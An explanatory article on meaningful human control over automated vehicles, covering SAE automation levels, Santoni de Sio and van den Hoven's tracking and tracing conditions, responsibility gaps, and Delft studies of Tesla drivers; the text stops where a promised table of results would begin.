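# Meaningful Human Control over Automated Vehicles and the Requirements of Tracking and Tracing

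## Automated driving and the question of human control

Meaningful human control is the idea that people, not software, should remain in control of an automated system and morally responsible for what it does, whether or not anyone operates it directly. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to road vehicles. The best-known account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), sets two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

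Driverless vehicles are now an ordinary commercial service in some cities. At the start of December, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a driverless service had newly opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents. Many more people own cars that steer and brake for them but leave them in charge. The two kinds of vehicle differ a good deal in what a person can control and what others can fairly expect of that person.

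### Who drives, who supervises and who takes over

Engineers and lawmakers mostly describe automation with the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. The levels classify features, not whole vehicles. One car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam system, and the level in use changes as the driver switches between them.

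| Level | Who drives | Who supervises | Who must take over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | No sustained automation to supervise | Does not arise | Emergency braking that steps in for a moment |
| 1 | The person, with help on either steering or speed | The person | The person, at once | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The person, while the system handles both steering and speed | The person, throughout | The person, at once | Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro |
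| 3 | The system, within set conditions | No person | The person, on request | A system for motorway traffic jams |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | No person | The system itself | A driverless taxi in one part of a city |
| 5 | The system, wherever a typical driver could cope | No person | The system itself | None on sale |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 a human is still driving, however much of the steering and braking the system does, because the system recognises only some of the hazards on the road and the driver has to catch the rest. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software, which the standard calls an automated driving system (ADS), perform the whole driving task while they are on. In *Levels of Automation*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) summarises Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system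 drives, you ride".

Everyday usage blurs the line. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, found MB.Drive Assist Pro impressive for a "Level 2++" system. SAE International recognises no such level and rules out fractions and qualifiers, so the owner of a "2++" car has exactly the duties of any other Level 2 driver. The international rule for approving driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), takes the same position: assistance neither replaces the driver nor shifts responsibility away from them. (UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the main international negotiations on vehicle rules.)

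Level 3 is still rare. Volkswagen began testing a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, in October 2026 and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026). In the United States, NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle on sale needs the driver's full attention at all times.

The manufacturer assigns the level of automation, and no set of tests can establish it, because the level reflects what the designers intended. SAE International gives the example of a person who falls asleep behind the wheel while a Level 3 system is driving. That person can no longer take over, but doing so is still their role, and the system is still Level 3. The level therefore defines what the person and the system are each supposed to do. Whether real people can perform their role is a separate, empirical question, and much of the dispute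 about human control concerns it.

### The driving task, its limits and the safe stop

The *dynamic driving task* is the real-time work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights or horn. It excludes choosing a destination or a departure time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains nearly the same definition and adds that operational work, such as a steering correction to stay in lane, happens over milliseconds, while tactical work, such as deciding to overtake, happens over seconds.

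The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, weather, speeds, times of day and sometimes a boundary on a map. It can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. An airport shuttle on a fenced track and a taxi in open city traffic can both be Level 4, so a system's level means little without its domain.

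A *fallback user* is the person who must resume driving when a Level 3 system asks them to. This person need not watch the road, but must be able to notice the request and act on it. SAE International compares the request to a fire alarm, which people can hear and respond to without having monitored it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, but that may not be enough. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites takeover times ranging from 2 to 26 seconds.

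When a trip cannot continue, the vehicle should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. At Level 4 the system must do this without human help, for instance by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and calling for help. In other cases it may stop in its lane. At Level 3 the fallback user is responsible for reaching this condition, although the vehicle may brake to a halt in its path if that user never responds. In EU law the stopping itself is called a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. The terminology is not settled, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, lists an amendment to the 2026 draft UN rules that replaces this term in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

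People outside the vehicle can also be involved. In *remote assistance*, they supply information or advice while the automated driving system continues to drive. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant looking through its cameras might see that the object is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. Someone who steers or brakes the car from a distance is engaged in *remote driving* and counts as a driver.

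### A phrase from the weapons debate

SAE International strongly discourages the widely used word "control". Engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it, and saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the vehicle. The philosophical work on meaningful human control is about the authority that people retain.

The idea of meaningful human control began with the debate over weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sort the ethical objections to these weapons into three groups. First, robots of the near future may be unable to tell combatants from civilians or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Second, some critics hold that a machine should never decide over a human life, however well it decides. Third, it may be difficult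 or impossible to hold anyone responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, responded to these worries with the principle that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.

Calvert and colleagues date the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2015 open letter in which scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. The NGO Article 36 had already used it in the title of a 2014 paper, so the letter probably spread the phrase rather than coining it.

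Governments and scholars agreed on the principle of meaningful human control well before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper to supply one. It was already fairly clear that "meaningful" should exclude two kinds of case, both of which apply to some car drivers. A person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but has too little information and too few options to control the outcome. A person whose actions do affect the outcome may still lack control if they cannot react properly in the circumstances, or if they misunderstand what the machine can do.

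The two philosophers extend the idea beyond the military because, they argue, human control and accountability matter wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, and transport accidents affect people's lives as much as military operations do. The weapons debate's objection to machines that choose human targets applies less to cars, since nobody builds a car in order to kill, but its worry about responsibility applies almost unchanged.

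Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is also practical for cars because it allows a person to be in control from far away and long beforehand. The person can exercise this control through the design of the vehicle, the road or the rules, as long as the tracking and tracing conditions hold. They reject the general requirement, made by some critics of autonomous weapons, that a human operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens. A comparable rule for traffic would make driverless cars impossible, since no one can approve every use of the brakes.

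### The responsibility gap

In 2016 a driver died in a crash after the car's software misclassified a large white truck ahead as sky. The car had driver assistance, so the driver was supposed to supervise it.

Suppose, going beyond the facts of the 2016 crash, that the driver had accepted responsibility for the system but had never learned about its trouble with pale objects against a bright sky. Having watched it cope with hundreds of trucks, the driver sincerely expected it to brake. Suppose too that the engineers knew about the weakness, but had designed the system for an attentive driver and considered it the driver's job to catch such errors. Then no one who understood the system had also accepted responsibility for what it did on the road. Blaming either the driver or the engineers for the death seems at least partly unfair, and no one can sensibly blame the software.

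This is a *responsibility gap*, in which harm has occurred but no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, arguing that people cannot predict or control what such machines will come to do. In the truck example, the gap arises without any machine learning, simply because different people have the knowledge and the duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders, and commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do.

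A gap in responsibility can remain even when somebody pays compensation. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature could name a person to take the blame, but if that person never had the relevant control, this would be unfair and courts might struggle to enforce it.

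Calvert and colleagues use a list of four responsibility gaps from Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. One is the gap in culpability just described. The other three arise when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, when citizens cannot get an explanation from public agencies, and when designers or users are not aware, able or motivated enough to recognise their obligations. The last gap exists before any crash, when it can still be corrected.

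### Two things called tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarize the tracing condition as the possibility of tracing an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Their full definition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold those effects against them. Recording data about how an outcome occurred is therefore not enough to meet the condition. Its purpose is largely preventive, since a person with this understanding is able, and has reason, to act before anyone gets hurt.

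*Traceability of records* is the ability to reconstruct from stored data what a vehicle and the people involved did. It can exist without the tracing requirement being met, and the requirement can be met without it.

Suppose the car in the truck example had a perfect recorder that kept every camera image, steering command and warning, along with the position of the driver's hands, all timed to a hundredth of a second. Investigators could replay the crash and find the exact moment when the software labelled the truck as sky. The tracing condition would still fail, because the driver did not understand the system and the engineers did not think they were responsible for its behaviour on the road.

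Suppose a small driverless shuttle with no recorder runs on a university campus. The engineer in charge knows from her own tests that it detects cyclists poorly in fog, so she takes it out of service on foggy days, and she accepts that she will have to answer for any injury it causes. One morning fog comes down faster than forecast, and the shuttle hits a cyclist before she can recall it. The tracing condition holds because a capable person understood the shuttle's limits and her own responsibility for its behaviour throughout. But nobody can establish how fast the shuttle was going or whether it braked, and outsiders have little evidence beyond her word of what she knew.

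Records matter to the moral condition as evidence, but vehicle data cover only some of what an investigator would want. If a log shows that a warning came half a second before impact, that counts heavily against treating the driver as the person in control. Evidence of what an engineer understood when she approved a software release is not in the log but in test reports, safety analyses, training records and signed approvals, mostly held by the manufacturer.

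Two on-board devices store much of the vehicle's part of the record. An *event data recorder* (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash severe enough to trigger it. A *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) records when the automation was on, what requests the automation issued to people and, under newer rules, what the automation detected and did. A UNECE working party included a DSSAD requirement in the draft global regulation it adopted in January 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

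## The tracking and tracing conditions

Tracking and tracing both come from a theory that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998 to explain when a person is morally responsible for an everyday action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted it to actions that people carry out through automated systems. Some of the difficulties with their account arise because the original theory was about people acting without machines.

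### Guidance control

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes in genes, upbringing and circumstances. Incompatibilists hold that responsibility requires a power to escape such causes, though they disagree about whether anyone has it. Compatibilists, including Fischer and Ravizza, deny that responsibility requires this power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the dispute, but a compatibilist theory suits their purpose. Handing a decision to a machine would seem to end responsibility if responsibility required a special power that only humans have. A compatibilist theory can instead make responsibility depend on how a decision comes about, so a process that runs partly through a machine may still qualify.

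Fischer and Ravizza call the relevant kind of control *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that leads to it (the "mechanism") is "moderately reason-responsive" and is the person's own.

A mechanism is reason-responsive if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would register a strong reason to act (or not to act) and produce the matching behaviour. Suppose someone with severe agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs help. She agrees that she ought to go out, and could do so without serious risk, but her phobia keeps her indoors. Her behaviour comes from her own mind, but the mechanism behind it is not reason-responsive, because she would stay indoors even if the reasons to go out were much stronger. Reason-responsiveness depends on how the mechanism works, not on whether the person can bring about the circumstances in which it would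 respond, just as a fuse can be sound even if no surge ever reaches it.

A mechanism is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must recognise, on suitable evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of those effects, for example by blaming her. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it and knew it was random. By contrast, a brainwashing victim's behaviour may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are the brainwasher's.

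### From reason-responsiveness to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If a car's software counts as part of the mechanism, one can check whether the people, vehicle and road together respond to reasons.

They use Robert Nozick's account of knowledge to make "responds" precise. According to Nozick, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Suppose a viewer watches Federer serve for the match in what she takes to be this year's Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. Rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the end of the previous year's final, which Federer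 also won. When play resumes, he wins again. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have held it even if he had lost, so she didn't know.

In driving, tracking requires that the system would brake if there were good reason to, and would not brake otherwise. Both conditions must hold across a range of situations, including many that never happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but only by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record on the road is likewise weak evidence of tracking, because a car might brake for hundreds of dark lorries and still fail to brake for a pale one.

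Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. It should also respond to the relevant facts, because a car that detects the road incorrectly can't respond properly to those reasons, even if its designers chose its goals well. Probabilistic systems can meet the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable they must be. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" suggest that a manufacturer's own confidence in the system is not enough.

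In other respects the tracking condition is permissive. Engineers can meet it by changing the surroundings instead of the vehicle. A car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road where it never meets them. The reasons the vehicle responds to must be human, but they can be those of designers, legislators or the public as well as those of the person in the driving seat.

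The reasons a system tracks can even be bad ones. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon the commander knows cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon still tracks the commander's reasons, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In their view, a morally good system must be under meaningful human control, but a system under such control may still do wrong.

### From ownership to tracing

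The word "tracing" was already common in moral philosophy, usually with the example of a drunk driver. At the moment of the crash, the driver may be too drunk to control anything, including their own decisions. They are still responsible, because responsibility traces back to their earlier choice to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

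The drunk driver example involves one person at two different times, whereas an automated vehicle involves many people and a lot of software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this difference with an example from aviation. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that pilots can override but defer to by default in split-second emergencies. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots should check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. If they could have checked but didn't, and the system later leaves them unable to avoid a collision, their responsibility traces back to that omission. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people failed in their work and the pilot could not have known, responsibility traces back to that person.

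Users have to check whether a system will let them meet their obligations, and designers have to make that check reasonably easy. A car owner can't make that check without a practical way to learn what the car fails to detect.

Tracing replaces Fischer and Ravizza's idea that the mechanism must be the person's own. It requires the same person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Engineers can't satisfy the condition through the vehicle and the road alone, because it also depends on institutions, including how a country trains and licenses drivers.

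### Ordering the reasons

A car changes lanes on a motorway. The driver wants to steer left to overtake a lorry, and wants to overtake it to reach the airport by six. The law also requires the driver to signal and leave a safe gap. These are all reasons for what the car does, and a designer needs some way to organise them.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) includes this *proximity scale* in its synthesis of a Delft University of Technology project that ran from 2017 to 2021. Distant reasons tend to be general, complex and remote in time, while near ones are simple and immediate. The scale builds on psychologist John Michon's division of driving into strategic tasks (planning the trip), tactical tasks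 (manoeuvres) and operational tasks (moment-to-moment movement).

| Reasons, from distant to near | Who typically holds them | Example | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and law | Society, legislators, regulators | Vehicles should not injure people | None |
| Plans | Driver or passenger | Reach the airport by six | Strategic |
| Intentions about manoeuvres | Driver | Overtake the lorry | Tactical |
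| Immediate intentions | Driver | Steer left now | Operational |

The rows divide a continuous scale for convenience. Michon's model covers one driver's work, so it does not include the legislator in the top row. Adding that row lets people who never touch the vehicle count as its controllers.

The scale also helps explain the claim that more automation can mean more human control. A driver who has fallen asleep has no immediate intentions about the brakes but still has a plan to get home alive. A car that detects the lack of response and stops safely serves that plan, unlike one that holds its speed.

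Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the scale with a rule that the system follows a near reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. A car following this rule would refuse an instruction to accelerate into a wreck hidden by fog, because doing so would conflict with the driver's more distant plan to arrive safely. They offer the rule only as an example, and a different policy might give more weight to the driver's freedom.

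### One car through both conditions

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) applied the tracking and tracing conditions to three crashes from 2016 and 2018, relying on preliminary reports for some of the facts. In one of them, a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla hit the trailer of a white truck. The Tesla had Level 2 automation and was a dual-mode car, meaning that either the driver or the software could steer and brake.

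The car responded to the driver's near reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had pressed the brake pedal. It did not respond to more distant reasons, such as the driver's plan to arrive alive or the interest of everyone on the road in avoiding a collision. The sensors missed the trailer, and the emergency braking system neither warned the driver nor braked. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the car failed the tracking condition, but also write that such systems "might in some sense" satisfy it for the driver. The two claims are consistent on the proximity scale because the car tracked the near reasons but not the distant ones.

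Investigators found that the emergency braking system was working as designed. A car can therefore fail the tracking condition without being defective in the ordinary sense, if its designers never built it to respond to the hazard. Whether this car failed the condition depends on whether it would also have missed similar trailers in similar light. The crash alone does not establish the failure, and Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that an accident need not mean a loss of control.

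No single person meets both parts of the tracing condition, though the driver and the designers are the obvious candidates. The driver could be expected to know that others would hold them responsible. But research on monitoring tasks suggests that people can't supervise a mostly reliable machine as closely as Level 2 requires, so Calvert and colleagues doubt that the driver could properly appreciate either the system's ability to react or their own. The designers understood the system's limits well enough to warn about them in the owner's manual, but according to the article, they did not fully see themselves as responsible for crashes because manufacturers used disclaimers to protect themselves.

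The argument about designers is the weaker of the two. A disclaimer is evidence of a company's legal strategy, and the engineers who built the system may have felt differently. Their emails, test reports and release approvals would be better evidence. Calvert and colleagues also extend their conclusion to partial automation in general, but three crashes can show only that a gap in control is possible, not how common it is.

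Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a way to put a number on tracing, which they call an evaluation cascade. Assessors consider four aspects:

- A: whether anyone or anything exerts operational control of the vehicle
- B: how far a human is involved
- C: how well a human understands the system and can use it
- D: how well a human understands their moral responsibility for it

They rate each candidate on each aspect, using a six-point scale with a maximum of 5. The best rating on an aspect, from any candidate, becomes the score for that aspect. The assessors then work from A to D and carry forward the lowest score so far. The final result is therefore

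min(best A, best B, best C, best D).

In the Delft group's demonstration, a dual-mode car received critical scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5. The first two scores were high because a person or the automated system was clearly driving and a human was clearly involved. The last two were low because no one had much understanding of the system's effects or of their own responsibility. The ratings are subjective, so their pattern is more informative than the exact final score.

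The scoring rule is flawed because the best scores for C and D can come from different people. For example, an engineer might understand the car perfectly but feel no responsibility for it, while the driver accepts full responsibility but understands almost nothing.

| Person | C: understands the system | D: understands their responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
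| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Best in column | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If A and B also score 5, this car gets full marks under the cascade, even though its engineer and driver are in the position that creates a responsibility gap. The synthesis describes C and D as abilities of "that agent", which suggests one person, but the calculation allows the two scores to come from different people. A better rule would take the lower of C and D for each person and then choose the person with the highest result. This rule never gives a higher score than the published method, so the dual-mode car would still get 2 at most.

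### Four kinds of responsibility gap

The usual worry about a car like this is that nobody can fairly be blamed for a death. This is the *culpability gap*, one of four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) describe in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

When there is a *moral accountability gap*, people are less able to explain their conduct to one another. Suppose a car swerves and injures a cyclist, who asks the driver why it swerved. If the driver can honestly say only "I don't know, it just did," the cyclist still has no explanation. The gap would remain even if an insurer paid at once and the cyclist blamed nobody.

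In a *public accountability gap*, officials can't explain a decision to citizens. An authority might approve a car's software, for example, without being able to say why it considered the software safe. Private companies can contribute to this gap when they take over functions that used to be public.

An *active responsibility gap* is a failure to recognise or meet obligations before anything goes wrong. Eleven Dutch driving examiners gave the Delft researchers an example in a focus group. They said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

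According to the Delft synthesis, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise proposals that treat only one of the four gaps, because the gaps have different causes. Software that can explain its decisions would help the driver answer the cyclist, but it would not improve the driver's attention. Legal personhood for AI systems, which some have proposed to settle liability, would not make engineers more aware of their duties. The tracing condition bears most directly on culpability and active responsibility, since it requires a person who knows enough to prevent harm and accepts that preventing it is their job.

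### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) worked out four properties that a design team can aim for, because neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. The properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, so they rest on argument rather than experiment.

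The paper's main example is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself under normal conditions, an ability its manufacturer emphasises in advertising. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must supervise at all times. The car does not check whether they do. If it needs help, it shows a message and sounds a loud alert.

The group first recommends an explicit *moral operational design domain*. This adds to the ordinary domain the conditions in which a system ought to work and the values it should respect there, such as safety, short journeys and independence for older people. These values can conflict, so designers have to consult the people affected and write down what they decide. For example, an operator might decide that a robotaxi should avoid the street outside a school at closing time, even if it is able to drive there at the speed limit.

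People's beliefs about the task, about what they and the software can do, and about who is in charge must also be compatible with the assumptions built into the software. The most dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as being in control. Advertising that emphasizes the car's autonomy makes this mismatch more likely.

For the division of work between human and machine, the group adopts a rule from the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

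ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Nobody should have authority over a task they can't perform, or be responsible for more than they have authority over. The driver in the example satisfies the second part of this rule because they have full authority to brake or steer at any time, but the first part is violated whenever their attention has drifted or the alert comes too late for them to react. More authority wouldn't help in those cases. The designers have to restore the driver's ability, or somebody else has to take over part of the responsibility.

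The last property is an explicit link between what the system does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone making a morally significant decision about the system should know that they are responsible for it, even if software will carry it out. Investigators should also be able to readily identify the human decisions behind any outcome. To make this possible, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. They admit that linking many people's decisions to many interacting technologies will be difficult.

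They also acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, which the engineer with the campus shuttle satisfied without a recorder. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, though not sufficient, so a shuttle whose operator logged nothing would arguably not be under meaningful human control. A log of decisions would also contain evidence of what people knew and approved, which a vehicle's recorder lacks.

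### Whose reasons count

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing on a green light when a pedestrian steps out against the red. The person in the car is late and wants to keep going, and the signal gives the car right of way. The pedestrian doesn't want to be hit. Everyone agrees that the car should brake, but the proximity scale only partly explains why. Under the priority rule, distant reasons override near ones, so the car should not act on the wish to hurry. But right of way and the protection of life are both distant reasons, and the scale does not rank one above the other.

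Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that an automated car will have to comply with all the traffic rules at all times, and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but possibly not with an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. This settles most conflicts between the driver and the law. It works less well when breaking a minor rule would protect someone. For example, a car could cross a solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more room.

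The Delft group replies that the theory was never meant to settle such questions. They hold that society should mostly decide which people and which reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues think that nobody should fix the answer once and for all. This is reasonable, since a theory of control doesn't have to be a complete theory of ethics. But as the original paper concedes, people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about what the system should have done. Two investigators could agree on every fact of a crash and still reach opposite verdicts. An auditor can therefore test tracking only after somebody has written down whose reasons take priority.

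In the Delft doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that designers need mechanisms to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. Suryana also treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end-state, which fits a condition that a car can meet to varying degrees.

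### Two meanings of "reason"

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher and one of Cavalcante Siebert's co-authors, has pointed out that the tracking condition is ambiguous because the reasons it refers to could be motivating or normative. A *motivating* reason is a consideration the person acts on, such as a driver's belief that the road is clear together with a wish to get home. A *normative* reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of an action, such as a child standing behind a parked van. If the driver hasn't seen the child, their motivating reasons favour accelerating but their normative reasons favour braking, so the car can't follow both.

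The Delft group mostly writes as if motivating reasons were the relevant kind. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, for instance, count all of a person's intentions, goals and plans as reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this can't be right, because the theory of guidance control only works with normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction responds to motivating reasons all the time, since the craving is one of them. They lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

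The designers could fix this fairly easily by keeping the proximity scale but filling it with good reasons, including those that the driver has overlooked. It is harder to use tracking to show who is responsible. Some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold that a good reason for one person is an equally good reason for anyone else in the same position. If so, the reason to brake for the child belongs no more to the driver than to the designer, and the car's tracking of that reason doesn't identify either of them as responsible.

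Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account could reject those moral theories, which would be a large commitment for a design framework. They could return to motivating reasons and give up the support of guidance control theory. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible and use tracking only to judge how the system behaves. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, and it is the most convincing. It also handles the case of the commander who orders an unlawful attack. On the normative reading, the weapon no longer tracks the relevant reasons, because there was no good reason for the attack, but the commander is still clearly responsible because they understood the weapon and knew that others would hold them to account.

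### How much one person has to know

If responsibility rests on tracing, it matters whether anyone can meet that condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves doubt that military commanders can. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the staff's ability to switch it off immediately, the software's resistance to tampering and the training of its operators. The driver of an automated vehicle would need to know what the car's sensors miss and in what weather, how much warning to expect, and how quickly they can react after half an hour of doing nothing. Even developers can't always predict how software that learns from data will behave.

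The condition's wording partly answers this. It requires someone to be "in the position to understand" the system's capabilities and possible effects, which takes less than understanding its inner workings. The shuttle engineer could act on tests showing that the software failed to detect cyclists in fog, even if she couldn't explain why it failed.

People can also rely on one another, as pilots rely on mechanics. But a company can't meet the condition by adding up what its employees know. If one team knows about the fog and another signs off the release, different people again hold the knowledge and the responsibility. Somebody has to receive the first team's findings, understand what they mean for people on the road and accept that the decision is theirs. That seems realistic for a senior engineer with enough time and access, but it is much less realistic for a private driver.

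Naming such a person in a law or an organisation chart doesn't make them meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that, however strict a commander's legal duty, a system may be outside meaningful human control if the commander lacks the training or experience to regard its actions as their own.

### Whether every gap needs filling

Some philosophers think responsibility gaps are a smaller problem than they seem. A handbook chapter, *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, classifies the responses. Sceptics deny that automation creates such gaps. Others accept that the gaps exist but see little cause for concern. Among those who are concerned, optimists believe technical or human measures can fill the gaps, and pessimists doubt it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defends a more optimistic view and challenges the pessimists to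 say exactly what the problem is.

John Danaher has raised the possibility that human responsibility is not always required. The idea is most plausible for tragic choices. If a crash is unavoidable and every option would injure someone, it may be a relief that no human has to choose the victim, and it isn't obvious that anyone would gain from having a person to blame.

Calvert and colleagues, in their 2023 chapter on vehicle design, reply briefly that this is "currently not how our world works", least of all in traffic, where so many people and machines interact. But this only describes current practice, which can change. The Delft synthesis gives better reasons. Where responsibility is unclear, the people who could prevent harm may be unable or unmotivated to do so, and victims may come to resent and distrust the technology.

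These reasons do not apply equally to all four gaps. A culpability gap may be tolerable when everyone involved did their job and an injury happened anyway. Many ordinary accidents are nobody's fault, and blaming someone just to close the gap would be unfair. An active responsibility gap is much harder to accept, because a known weakness in a car's software may remain as long as nobody sees fixing it as their job.

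## What studies found about drivers' control over partial automation

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to measure tracking and tracing among people who use partial automation, rather than infer them from crashes. Most of this work concerns Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise at all times. The samples are small or self-selected, but the results suggest that drivers' sense of control can differ from the control they actually have.

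### What Tesla users reported

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, both Level 2 systems. The drivers described using Autopilot mainly on highways, while FSD Beta also made turns and changed lanes on ordinary streets. Tesla warned beta users that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

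The interviewers recruited participants through Tesla groups on social media and owners' forums, then asked them to refer others. They concentrated on the United States and Canada, where the beta was available. Tesla had already selected the beta users, partly by their safety scores. The interviews, held over Zoom, lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants worked through a written list of questions largely by themselves, to limit the interviewer's influence. The researchers excluded four interviews in German, leaving a sample of 99. Nobody had asked the participants about meaningful human control, so the researchers looked for evidence of it in answers to other questions.

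For tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance. They judged whether a feature met the manufacturer's expectations by checking if it had behaved as Tesla's website describes, and whether it met the driver's expectations by checking if the driver expressed trust or a feeling of safety.

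Blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance met both sets of expectations in more than 80% of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said the braking had prevented a crash when the car ahead stopped suddenly. Another said the car would have driven over a piece of wood at highway speed if they hadn't taken over. Drivers also complained of phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Drivers sometimes felt unsafe even when a feature worked as described, for example when the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

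Tesla's description sets a low standard for tracking, since a feature can work as designed and still miss a hazard, as in the 2016 truck crash. The coding also required judgement. One driver's car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues write that the lane feature was functioning as intended, but they code the incident as a failure to function as intended. They recommend that future studies have more than one person code the answers.

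An earlier analysis of the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), used a different test. It compared what the car did with what the driver wanted it to do when accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping its lane. The totals below are sums of the paper's counts for these four tasks.

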